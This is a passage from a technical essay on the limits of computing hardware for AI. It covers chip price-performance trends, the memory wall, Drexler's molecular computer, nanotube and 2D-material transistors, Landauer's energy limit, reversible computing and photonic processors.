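A forecast like Hall's depends more on a chip's price-performance than on its speed. Estimates of how long price-performance takes to double range from 1.7 to 2.6 years.

| Estimate | Chips | Measure of speed | Price | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier study | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit, ordinary cores | Launch price | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, leading chips | Leading data-centre GPUs | Peak operations per second | Includes a share of the server, adjusted for inflation | 2.6 years |
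| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, matrix units once available | Launch price, not adjusted | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Operations multiplied by bits per number | Estimated purchase price, adjusted for inflation | 1.7 years |

The Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs bases its main estimate on 32-bit speeds alone, which leaves out the gains from matrix units and shorter numbers. The study found slightly shorter doubling times of about 2.3 years for the 91 GPUs with known 16-bit speeds and prices, and 2.07 years for GPUs that researchers used for machine learning, but both differences could be due to chance. Del Sozzo and colleagues use matrix-unit speeds for chips that have them, so their trend includes the gain from those units. They found no price for about a third of their chips.

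Epoch AI estimates that leading hardware delivers 30% more computation per dollar each year, counting the server as well as the chip. It tracks ordinary cores and matrix units separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue for combining them because they compete for space on the same chip. Combining them seems right for measuring past progress, but forecasters should be wary of extending the combined trend because it includes a one-time change of design.

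The newest estimate from Epoch AI is the fastest, at 49% a year, even though its measure gives no credit for simply halving the precision. It covers only three years, and growth during them was very uneven. Price-performance rose by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch's range for the true rate is 36% to 66%. The estimate also prices Google's and Amazon's chips near what they cost to make, which flatters them. Still, the short period can't be the whole explanation. Epoch finds that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 provides about 37 times as much per dollar as its P100 of 2016, and that also works out at about 49% a year. (That comparison includes the arrival of matrix units.)

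These differences compound over a long forecast. Over 20 years, doubling every 2.5 years multiplies price-performance by 256, and doubling every 1.7 years multiplies it by about 3,500. Hall's annual doubling would have multiplied it by about a million.

### Chips that wait for data

Arithmetic speed has improved much faster than memory speed. A processor can't use numbers until they arrive from memory, so slow memory limits how fast it can compute. Engineers call this limit the memory wall.

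Nvidia gives its Rubin chip a speed of 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. Suppose the chip runs a language model with 70 billion weights for one user. At two bytes each, the weights fill 140 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each word or piece of a word. It then does one multiplication and one addition per weight:

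reading: (140 × 10^9 bytes) / (19.2 × 10^12 bytes per second) ≈ 7.3 milliseconds

arithmetic: (140 × 10^9 operations) / (4 × 10^15 operations per second) ≈ 0.035 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time. Making them ten times faster would hardly help this user.

A company can use the idle circuits by serving many users together, since the chip can apply each weight to everyone's text before fetching the next one. In this example, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equal time with about 208 users, if we ignore the extra memory each user's text requires. Training has less of this problem because it already processes many examples at once.

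Using shorter numbers reduces the time it takes to read a model from memory, but it speeds up arithmetic even more, which widens the gap between the two. With 4-bit weights, Rubin reads the model four times as fast, in 1.8 milliseconds. Its arithmetic is almost nine times as fast at that precision, so it has to serve about 450 users at once to make full use of its arithmetic units.

In 2007 the C870 could do about 4.5 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 can do about 275 at 16 bits, and Rubin about 208, so the latest memory has slightly narrowed the gap. Epoch AI's *AI chips* similarly reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A measure based on FLOP/s alone would have left out much of that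 improvement.

Moving data also takes energy. In the figures Dally uses, from an older manufacturing process, reading a 32-bit number from memory outside the chip takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying it by another. Optical links are one proposed way to move data with less energy. Memory has also limited chip supply. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM) perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production in late 2025, so better transistors in the processor would not have removed that limit.

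### Whether the gains can be repeated

All these improvements are incremental in the sense used here, even though they produced a thousandfold gain in ten years. A 2026 chip still multiplies and adds with silicon transistors, and a network trained on matrix units learns by the same procedure as one trained on ordinary cores.

But the gains are narrower than those forecasters had in mind in 2006. A faster clock sped up nearly every program, while a matrix unit doesn't speed up a chess program's pruning or most other software. Cheap computation has therefore favoured neural networks over other routes to AI. Neural networks also influenced chip design, since Nvidia added matrix units five years after AlexNet had shown that the networks were worth building hardware for. This complicates claim (b), that better hardware comes first and the methods follow.

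Of the sources of improvement, lower precision has the clearest limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, those two could make chips at most four times as fast, but Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". The loss of accuracy may rule out both halvings. Four bits allow only 16 values, and if these are evenly spaced whole numbers, 1.5 has to become 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Dally shows that spacing the values in proportion to their size cuts the worst error to 9%, and that giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale helps further. These methods make 4-bit arithmetic more usable but don't shorten the numbers.

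Recent gains in chip speed already depend heavily on using the shortest numbers. Between Nvidia's B200 and Rubin chips, peak speed at 16 bits rose about 1.8-fold. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a 3.5-fold rise for training at 4 bits. Buyers who can't train their networks at 4-bit precision get about half the advertised improvement.

Sparsity could go further if networks still work with more than half their weights at zero, and designers can add more dies as long as customers accept the cost and the heat. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rates, since many of the gains came from short-term solutions of this kind. Dally is more hopeful and told Merritt's readers to expect further gains from number formats, sparsity, memory and circuits. In 2024 he estimated a further gain of about tenfold in hardware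 efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. At the pace of the previous 12 years, chips would achieve all of that gain in about four years.

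## Nanotechnology and the physical limits of smaller devices

Hall's price forecast relied on nanotechnology. Defined broadly as structures under 100 nanometres, nanotechnology already included ordinary chips. According to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), the newest factories made wires 90 nanometres wide, and companies were equipping the first 65-nanometre plants. Nanotechnology in this sense did keep chips improving, since it was the next stage of ordinary chipmaking.

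K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, used it for a more ambitious idea called molecular manufacturing. He proposed molecular machines that would bring reactive molecules together one at a time, so that every atom of a product ended up where its designer wanted it. The products could be any size, so a rocket motor built this way would count as nanotechnology in Drexler's sense, but a microscopic gear carved out of silicon would not.

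### Drexler's mechanical computer

In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, Drexler worked out what such machines might build, including a computer with no electronics. Freitas (1999) explains in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that the computer's main parts would be sliding rods about a nanometre wide, with knobs along their sides, that cross at right angles. When a rod slides forward, one of its knobs can block a knob on a crossing rod and keep that rod from moving.

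Rods can perform logic just by blocking one another's movement. Suppose a rod represents 1 if it has moved and 0 if it hasn't, and either of two input rods can block an output rod by moving. The output rod can then move only if both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone.

Drexler's example has a million gates in a cube 400 nanometres on a side. The same footprint on Apple's M1 chip holds about 21 transistors. Freitas gives the speed as about a billion operations per second and the power as 60 nanowatts. A watt is a joule per second, so the computer would do

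10^9 / (6 × 10^-8) ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 operations per joule.

Worth's *Nanosystems*, a review of Drexler's book, quotes the book's list of claims, which rounds this to 10^16 instructions per second per watt. At that rate, a computer could match Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed using one watt, while the brain uses about 20. Drexler also listed compact parallel computers that would carry out 10^21 instructions per second. If each instruction did the work of one floating-point operation, such a machine could, in under six hours, do as much calculation as GPT-4's training required.

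Mechanical parts are slower than electronic ones, but they are easier to understand and model. A push travels along a diamond rod at about the speed of sound, and Freitas estimated that electronic devices might switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Worth saw the mechanical design as an exploration of engineering techniques, and expected real products of molecular manufacturing to use electronics. If so, the design gives a cautious estimate of what atomically precise parts could do, but it doesn't show how to make them.

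### The National Research Council's assessment

Congress had asked the council whether molecular self-assembly could manufacture materials and devices. In self-assembly, the random motion of heat brings parts together until they settle into a stable pattern, as water molecules do when they freeze. The committee judged this feasible for materials and simple devices. Complex products were harder, because simple self-assembly can't correct errors. If each of n parts has a probability p of going wrong, the chance of a perfect product is

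(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np).

With an average of one error per million parts, a product with a million parts has no errors 37% of the time, and one with ten million parts has none about once in 22,000 attempts.

The committee also examined Drexler's broader idea. It found that the arguments for molecular manufacturing used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key steps. Researchers could model the necessary tools on a computer but couldn't build them. The committee compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets and to studies of space elevators. Engineers went on to build the rockets but not the elevators, so the comparison doesn't settle whether molecular manufacturing can be built. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments.

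It also estimated that ordinary chipmaking would reach the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the smallest printable feature kept halving every five years. But silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small, so the industry would need a new device to justify the expense.

Drexler's supporters mostly welcomed the assessment. In *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, a post for the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Christine called it "quite good compared to previous reports out of DC" and asked for money for proof-of-principle studies. Christine also guessed that Peter Diamandis, who sat on both the committee and Foresight's board, had played a big part in it. If so, the assessment was less independent than it looks. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, another group of supporters, expected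 the assessment to speed up research and warned of catastrophe if nobody prepared, according to KurzweilAI's *Nanotechnology Report Creates Urgency for Preparation* (2006).

Fifty years after Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on building at very small scales, Adam Keiper wrote in The New Atlantis that none of the federal nanotechnology budget had gone to Drexler's kind of work, or even to the exploratory experiments the committee had called for. Keiper also quoted Drexler's summary of the assessment, that only experiments could answer the critical questions and that such research deserved support.

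Drexler had originally cited biology as evidence that molecular machines are possible, especially the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells. In a comment on the same article, Richard Jones, author of the book *Soft Machines*, replied that biological machines work on quite different principles from scaled-down gears and rods, because physics in water at the nanoscale is so different from everyday mechanics. The ribosome therefore proves that some molecular machines can build things, but not that Drexler's would work.

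### What researchers can build now

By 2026 researchers had demonstrated a few of the missing steps. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move single atoms, to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and join them step by step into short chains (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) describes adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it. In this kind of chemistry, mechanically positioning the molecules directs which bonds form, as Drexler's scheme requires. Cowie and colleagues still call complete control over atoms and their bonds "a central challenge".

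Manufacturing is much further off. Drexler's mechanical computer would weigh about 10^-16 kilograms, as much as some five billion carbon atoms. A single microscope placing one atom per second would need about 160 years to build it. Drexler also claims that each device could perform a million operations per second and that one-kilogram products could be made in under three hours. A kilogram of carbon has about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at one atom per operation, making the product in that time would take about five million billion devices working together. Other molecular machines would have to make those devices.

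*Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) describes Drexler's molecular factory as still a long-term goal, although researchers can now fold DNA into programmed shapes and use AI to design proteins. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have also now built an AI system that can help place molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). In *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, Hall suggested that advanced AI might well arrive before molecular manufacturing because AI didn't need it, and so far he has been right about the order.

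### Transistors made from other materials

Other researchers have tried to replace the silicon in transistors, a more modest aim that doesn't require atomically precise factories.

A carbon nanotube is a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon rolled into a tube about a nanometre wide. Keast and colleagues described an experimental nanotube transistor that performed ten times as well as a silicon one of the same shape. But engineers had trouble positioning the tubes correctly in a circuit, and some tubes conduct like metal and never switch off. To avoid the positioning problem, Max Shulaker's group at MIT spread tubes over the whole wafer in 2019 and removed those outside the transistors. The group also chose circuit designs that worked despite a few metallic tubes. Its processor, RV16X-NANO, had 14,702 transistors and ran a short test program.

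Graphene is the same sheet of carbon laid flat. Electrons move through it about 15 times as easily as through silicon, and chipmakers can pattern a flat sheet with their usual methods. But graphene has no band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have. Silicon has one, which lets a gate cut off the current. A graphene transistor can reduce the current but can't properly stop it, so a chip with billions of them would waste enormous amounts of power. Radio circuits can tolerate this because they amplify signals without having to switch off. IBM built a radio receiver with three graphene transistors in 2014. Ten years later, Walt de Heer's group at Georgia Tech reported a form of graphene, grown on silicon carbide, that has a usable band gap. That removes a basic objection to graphene logic, but a processor made from the material is still a long way off.

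Molecular electronics would use single molecules, or very thin layers of them, as switches. Chemists can make vast numbers of identical molecules only a nanometre or two across, but it is hard to attach metal contacts without damaging them. *System-Level Design and Simulation of Nanomemories and Nanoprocessors* (Das, Picconatto and colleagues, October 2006) describes designs and simulations of whole computers on this scale. Keast and colleagues were sceptical of one popular design, a grid of crossed wires with a molecule at each crossing, because they thought it too simple for general logic. They said that adding the missing functions would turn each crossing into a transistor. Researchers were still working on the contacts twenty years later. *Turning molecules into reliable electronic devices* (Zewe, 2026) reports that an MIT team had found a way to build molecular materials into nanoscale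 devices without damaging them.

Some other materials form sheets only a few atoms thick and, unlike graphene, have a band gap. One is molybdenum disulfide, whose sheets are three atoms thick. A gate controls such a thin channel very well, which could allow shorter transistors than silicon does. The obstacles are growing large sheets without defects and making good electrical contact with them. In 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from about 5,900 molybdenum disulfide transistors. A Penn State team built a simpler computer the same year from molybdenum disulfide and tungsten diselenide.

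| Processor | Channel material | Transistors | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 4004 (1971) | Silicon | 2,300 | 740 kHz |
| MIT (2019) | Carbon nanotubes | 14,702 | at most about 1 MHz |
| Fudan (2025) | Molybdenum disulfide | about 5,900 | 1 kHz |
| Penn State (2025) | Two sheet materials | more than 2,000 | up to 25 kHz |
| Apple M1 (2020) | Silicon | 16 billion | 3.2 GHz |

These machines are at roughly the stage silicon had reached in the 1970s. They show that the materials can perform logic, but not that they can do so better than silicon.

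In the IBM processor that Keast and colleagues described, the wires used more than half of the switching power, so even ideal transistors would have saved less than half. About 10% of the wires accounted for more than 90% of the wiring power. Shortening those wires, perhaps by stacking circuits in layers, could save almost as much power as ideal transistors would.

### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

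Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith applied to the brain, holds for any material. We can derive its limit from the memory in Drexler's mechanical computer, which stores a bit as a ball in the left or right half of a closed compartment. To erase the bit, the machine has to move the ball to the left half using the same steps whichever half it started in. It removes the barrier between the halves, which lets the ball move through the whole volume V, and then pushes a piston in from the right until only V/2 is left.

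Heat keeps the ball moving, so it presses on the piston like a gas with a single molecule. When the volume is v, the pressure is kT/v, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The work needed to push the piston in slowly is

∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules,

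and all of it ends up as heat. A different mechanism can't avoid the cost. Erasing turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy (a measure of disorder) by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics then requires the surroundings to gain at least that much entropy, in the form of heat.

Nvidia's H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations per second and uses 700 watts, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. The newer B200 needs about 4.5 × 10^-13 joules. The H100 uses about 240 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, but chips can't become 240 million times more efficient, partly because a single operation erases many bits.

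An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. If the output is 0, there are three possible pairs of inputs, and the gate has lost the information about which pair it received. With random inputs, it loses an average of about 1.2 bits per operation. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers that has 16 AND gates and 12 small adders. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much circuitry, and a real chip also needs circuits to control the calculation and move the data. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock tick, although some of them serve other purposes.

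Chips also need a safety margin against heat, which can flip a bit by accident. If flipping a bit takes energy E, the chance that heat flips it on any one attempt is roughly e^(−E/kT). That chance is one in two for E = kT ln 2 and about 4 in 10^18 for E = 40kT. Reliable switching therefore takes at least ten times the energy of the Landauer limit, and perhaps several hundred times.

Most of the remaining gap comes from the wires. Charging and discharging a wire takes an energy equal to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, with a capacitance of 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre. At 0.7 volts, one such wire uses

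2 × 10^-10 × 240 × 10^-9 × 0.7² ≈ 2.4 × 10^-17 joules,

or about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. The capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed since 2007.

### How far conventional chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the lowest energy per operation that conventional chips could reach, using this formula:

energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²).

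They chose a plausible range for each quantity in an ideal 4-bit processor, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors switched per operation and an operating voltage of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and combined them. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule, or about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

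One standard deviation of the estimate is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. Some of the ranges look generous. At 0.1 volts, the 60-millivolt rule means a transistor can pass at most about 46 times as much current when on as when off, which makes it a poor switch. The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to fetch data from memory outside the chip. According to figures Ho and colleagues collected, fetching one bit takes about 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation. For programs that constantly wait for memory, the possible improvement may be well below 207-fold.

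A 207-fold gain takes 7.7 doublings. The paper cites a doubling time of about 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics processors at 32 bits. At that pace, conventional chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s. The B200 has already achieved a factor of about 1.6 of the 207-fold gain.

The energy limit also restricts how cheap computation can become. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That electricity cost would remain even if the chip were free. Free chips that were also 207 times as efficient would make computation about 2,200 times cheaper than on an H100, if electricity prices stayed the same. Hall's curve, which doubles every year, would reach that improvement in 11 years.

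### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use less energy. This approach, called reversible computing, needs logic gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. A Fredkin gate, for example, has three inputs and three outputs. It swaps the second and third bits if the first is 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is 0. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, so it erases no information.

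A reversible computer runs a calculation, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every part to its starting position and recovers most of the energy. Only the copy of the answer eventually has to be erased. According to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, ordinary designs erase 0.1 to 1 bit per gate per cycle, while a reversible design erases fewer than 0.0001. Drexler's mechanical computer has reversible logic, which Freitas says uses about 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle, less than a two-hundredth of the Landauer limit. Its 10,000 registers still erase bits, and if each erased one bit per cycle, they would account for about half of the computer's 60 nanowatts.

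*Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes a later design that replaces sliding rods with stiff bars on pivots, which avoids most of the friction. The basic part is a lock with two inputs, in which moving either one jams the other. Simulations suggested that a molecular version would use far less energy than electronic computers, but the team had not built a working system at any size.

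Running every calculation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine saves energy only if it runs slowly, so a company would need more hardware for the same output. With H100s, the hardware costs ten times as much as the electricity, so running twice as many chips at half speed would cost far more than it saved. Reversible computing makes economic sense only if hardware becomes much cheaper, which molecular manufacturing might achieve, or if electricity becomes much more expensive.

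### More computation from the same electricity

If the energy efficiency of conventional chips does improve 207-fold, the electricity that trained GPT-4 would power about 200 times as many operations on the best possible chip as on an H100. That gain would be large, but AI developers have already increased training computation by more than that through other means. Grok 4's training in 2025 took about 1,700 times as much computation as GPT-3's in 2020, and much of the increase came from using more chips for longer. Reversible or molecular computers could improve energy efficiency far more than 207-fold if they worked as their designers hoped.

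In every case, though, the better device would run the same programs. It could make training a network affordable, but someone would still have to supply the training method. Hall expected nanotechnology to produce finer instruments for observing the brain at work, and he hoped researchers would learn from the brain how to write the missing program. Large language models instead learned mainly from text, using methods that did not depend on such instruments.

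## Computing with light

Most of the energy a conventional chip uses beyond the physical minimum goes into charging and discharging wires. A beam of light has no wire to charge, loses little energy crossing a chip, and can pass through another beam. Engineers have therefore long hoped to replace some of a computer's electric signals with light, to do the arithmetic or to carry the data.

### What people expected around 2006

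Researchers first hoped to build an optical transistor, in which one beam of light switches another on and off. AT&T's Bell Laboratories demonstrated a simple digital processor with optical switches in 1990. Other researchers built optical neural networks in the 1980s, but McMahon (2023) writes in *The physics of optical computing* that this work "fizzled". Electronic chips were improving faster than any rival, and interest in neural networks faded.

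By 2006 the more promising idea was a special-purpose optical processor. Kurzweil's 2005 book gave the example of a machine from the Israeli company Lenslet that multiplied a list of 256 numbers by a 256-by-256 matrix 125 million times a second. That is about 8 trillion multiplications a second, far more than any graphics chip of the time could do. Nvidia's chips reached a comparable speed in 2016.

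In September 2006, Intel and the University of California, Santa Barbara, announced a laser built into a silicon chip. Silicon is a poor light source because its electrons mostly give up their energy as heat. The team took indium phosphide, which emits light when a current flows through it, and bonded it on top of light-guiding channels in the silicon. Chipmakers could then hope to mass-produce lasers with their usual methods. Intel wanted these lasers for fast data links inside and between computers, and didn't present them as a way to calculate.

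### How a photonic chip multiplies

A photonic chip can represent a number by the amplitude of a light wave, which is the height of its peaks. The basic part is an interferometer. It combines two beams and splits them between two paths, delays the light in one path, and combines them again. Where peaks meet peaks the light gets stronger, and where peaks meet troughs it gets weaker. If the incoming amplitudes are a and b, and the delay shifts the wave by an angle θ, the outgoing amplitudes are

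a sin(θ/2) + b cos(θ/2) and a cos(θ/2) − b sin(θ/2),

apart from a shift that affects both equally. With θ at 60 degrees, the first output is 0.5a + 0.87b. The interferometer has multiplied two numbers by two weights and added the results, and a small heater that changes θ can change the weights.

A mesh of interferometers extends this to many beams. Any matrix is equivalent to a rotation, then a stretch, then another rotation. For 64 beams, each of the two rotations takes 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 interferometers and the stretch takes 64, for a total of 4,096, one for each number in the matrix. Detectors at the far end turn the light into electric currents. Detectors respond only to brightness, so the chip first mixes each output with a reference beam to show whether the number is positive or negative.

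Other designs use the brightness of light to represent numbers. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from Heidelberg with nine inputs and three outputs. Each weight is a tiny shutter that lets through a set fraction of the light. If beams of brightness 0.8 and 0.5 pass through shutters set to 0.5 and 0.2, a detector that collects both beams measures 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Brightness can't be negative, so the chip represents each weight as the difference between two shutters' settings.

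### Why light could save energy

Optical computing is appealing because light loses little energy on its way through the chip, and because many beams of different colours can share a path. In principle, a matrix multiplication by interference could even use less energy than the Landauer limit allows a digital chip, because interference erases no information. News reports often cite the speed of light instead, a kind of explanation that McMahon calls neat, plausible and wrong. For example, Jiang (2026), in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*, writes that photons travel much faster than electrons.

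The overhead comes from converting data at the edges of the chip. A computer's memory holds digital numbers, so a converter has to turn each input into a voltage that sets a beam, and another has to turn each detector's current back into a digital number. A 64-by-64 matrix needs 64 conversions on the way in and 64 on the way out, and the light does 64 × 64 = 4,096 multiplications. That is 32 multiplications per conversion, compared with 500 for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix.

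This calculation assumes that the weights are already in place. Loading them takes another 4,096 conversions. If an N-by-N chip processes B lists of inputs before it needs new weights, then

conversions per multiplication = 1/B + 2/N.

At N = 64, the chip needs 0.041 conversions per multiplication for 100 lists and 1.03 for a single list. If each conversion took one picojoule, to pick an illustrative figure, the chip would spend about 0.04 picojoules per multiplication on conversions with 100 lists and about one with a single list. Nvidia's H100 uses about 1.4 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition, including most of its other work. The optical chip therefore loses almost all of its advantage if it uses each set of weights only once.

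Reloading the weights also takes time. The Heidelberg prototype needs 62 milliseconds to change its 27 weights, long enough to process 62 million lists of inputs at the speed its designers project. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay to the control electronics and say the optical parts could change much faster.

Large language models have far more weights than any photonic chip can hold. The largest photonic processor described below holds 65,536 at a time. To run a model with 70 billion weights, it would have to load new weights more than a million times for every word the model produced. A company could avoid this reloading by buying more than a million processors and storing a different share of the weights on each. It could also reduce the reloading by processing many users' requests together, as companies do with electronic chips.

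### Noise, nonlinearity, memory and size

A photonic chip represents a number by the strength of the light, so any disturbance changes the answer, whereas a slightly weak 1 in a digital chip still counts as a 1. The Heidelberg prototype's results were off by about 19% on a single reading. Averaging four readings cut the error to 11%, and averaging more cut it to about 3%, where it levelled off mainly because the weights were slightly wrong.

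Random errors shrink only with the square root of the number of readings averaged, so halving the error takes four times as many readings. Each extra bit of precision requires halving the error, so going from 4 bits to 8 by averaging takes 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 times as many readings, while a digital multiplier needs only about four times the circuitry. *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), from the American photonic chip maker Lightmatter, likewise states that the energy needed grows exponentially or faster with precision. McMahon considers anything above about 10 bits difficult for any analog computer. Neural networks suit optical computing better than most programs do because they can often run on 8 bits or fewer. But lower precision has also made the electronic chips that optical ones compete with much cheaper to run.

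A neural network also needs a step between its layers that isn't a matrix multiplication, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Without it, extra layers add nothing, because multiplying by one matrix and then another is the same as multiplying once by a third. This step is hard to do with light because beams barely affect each other unless they are very intense. According to Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, an optical part for this job would have to be fast, use little energy, strengthen the signal so that it survives many layers, and suit ordinary silicon factories. They know of none that does all of this. Most designs therefore return to electronics after each layer, which adds the overhead of another round of conversions.

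Optical logic has the same difficulty. *Reconfigurable optical arithmetic logic unit and its applications* attributes the slow progress of all-optical designs to limited switching speeds, high power requirements and unsuitable materials. McMahon thinks a competitive general-purpose optical computer is not yet feasible.

Light is also hard to store. Many photonic chips hold each weight with a heater, which draws power even when the processor is idle. Some materials can switch between a glassy and a crystalline state and keep their setting without power. Zhou and Dong see these as a promising replacement for heaters, but say they need to be faster to write, last longer and hold more distinguishable levels. Even then, the data would come from electronic memory, so the memory wall would remain.

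Finally, optical parts are large, because they can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light. McMahon gives densities of about a million parts per square centimetre for flat photonic chips and 10 billion for transistors. These figures somewhat overstate electronics' advantage, since heat prevents an electronic chip from switching more than a few percent of its transistors in any one tick, but the gap is still hard to close. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that each 128-by-128 core in Lightmatter's processor measures 14 by 25 millimetres. That is about 0.02 square millimetres per weight, enough room for nearly three million transistors at the density of Apple's M1.

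The company's researchers say the design could grow to 512 by 512 weights on one piece of silicon. At the present size per weight, such a core would cover about 5,600 square millimetres. A standard machine can print only 858, so the parts would have to shrink to less than a sixth of their present area. Larger cores also lose more light and are more affected by stray signals and temperature changes, according to *Emerging integrated photonic neural network technologies for artificial intelligence*.

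### Photonic processors since 2025

Lightmatter's processor comes closest to running ordinary AI programs. It combines four photonic cores with electronic control chips and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, using a format in which blocks of numbers share a scale. It ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the 2018 language model BERT, and a program that learned to play Atari games. Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* that, on one set of small photographs, the processor kept 97.8% of the accuracy of a 32-bit digital calculation without retraining.

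This was an advance in accuracy, but Dumé's headline overstates the rest. The processor uses 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light, and performs about 0.82 trillion operations per joule. The H100, from 2022, performs about 1.4 trillion at 16 bits and is 15 times as fast. Lightmatter's figure also covers only the processor. It excludes the power used by the two conventional Intel processors in each of the company's servers, which hold up to eight of Lightmatter's own. In heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, Lightmatter's chief executive, Nicholas Harris, calls the device the first "non-transistor-based technology" to do complex real-world tasks this precisely, although the package contains 50 billion transistors.

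Liu and colleagues at Lightelligence, a rival company, published their own processor, PACE, at the same time. PACE has a 64-by-64 array and takes about 3 nanoseconds for each pass. It handles problems that involve choosing many yes-or-no values to get the best total score. The light computes the effect of the current choices, electronics updates them, and the cycle repeats until the choices stop changing. Dumé reports that PACE does this 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors, but a problem this small leaves a graphics processor almost idle. By McMahon's figures, an H100 graphics processor can do about 4 million 8-bit multiplications in one clock tick, and PACE's problem requires only 4,096 at a time.

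*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft machine designed to avoid most of the conversions. In it, 16 tiny lamps shine through a panel of adjustable pixels onto 16 detectors. Analog electronics apply the nonlinear step and feed the result back to the lamps, so the signal becomes digital only at the end. The machine runs networks that process their own output repeatedly until it stops changing, which also helps with noise. For example, if the rule is "halve the number and add 1", the answer settles at 2 from any starting point, and each round halves any earlier error.

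The machine classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothes, and it solved a 41-variable problem in settling financial trades. It holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. In the smaller version, a conventional computer first reduces each picture from 784 numbers to 16. That step uses 12,544 weights, so the optical part holds only about 2% of the network's weights.

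Kalinin and colleagues project that a machine with 100 million weights would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, over 100 times the efficiency of a leading graphics processor. Such a machine would have about 390,000 times as many weights as the one they built. They envision machines of up to 2 billion weights, made from about 1,000 optical modules. At that rate, a 70-billion-weight language model would take about 35,000 modules.

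The Heidelberg chip reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on a sample of 400 small photographs. Its designers project that the whole system would perform 22 billion operations per joule, with converters and amplifiers using most of the power. *LightIN*, a chip with a true interferometer mesh, is more efficient, at 1.875 picojoules per multiplication and addition, but it handles only a 4-by-4 matrix.

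| System | Weights held at once | Precision | Trillion operations per second | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 65,536 | 16-bit, shared scale | 65.5 | 0.82 |
| PACE, from Liu and colleagues | 4,096 | 7.6 bits | about 2.7 | not stated |
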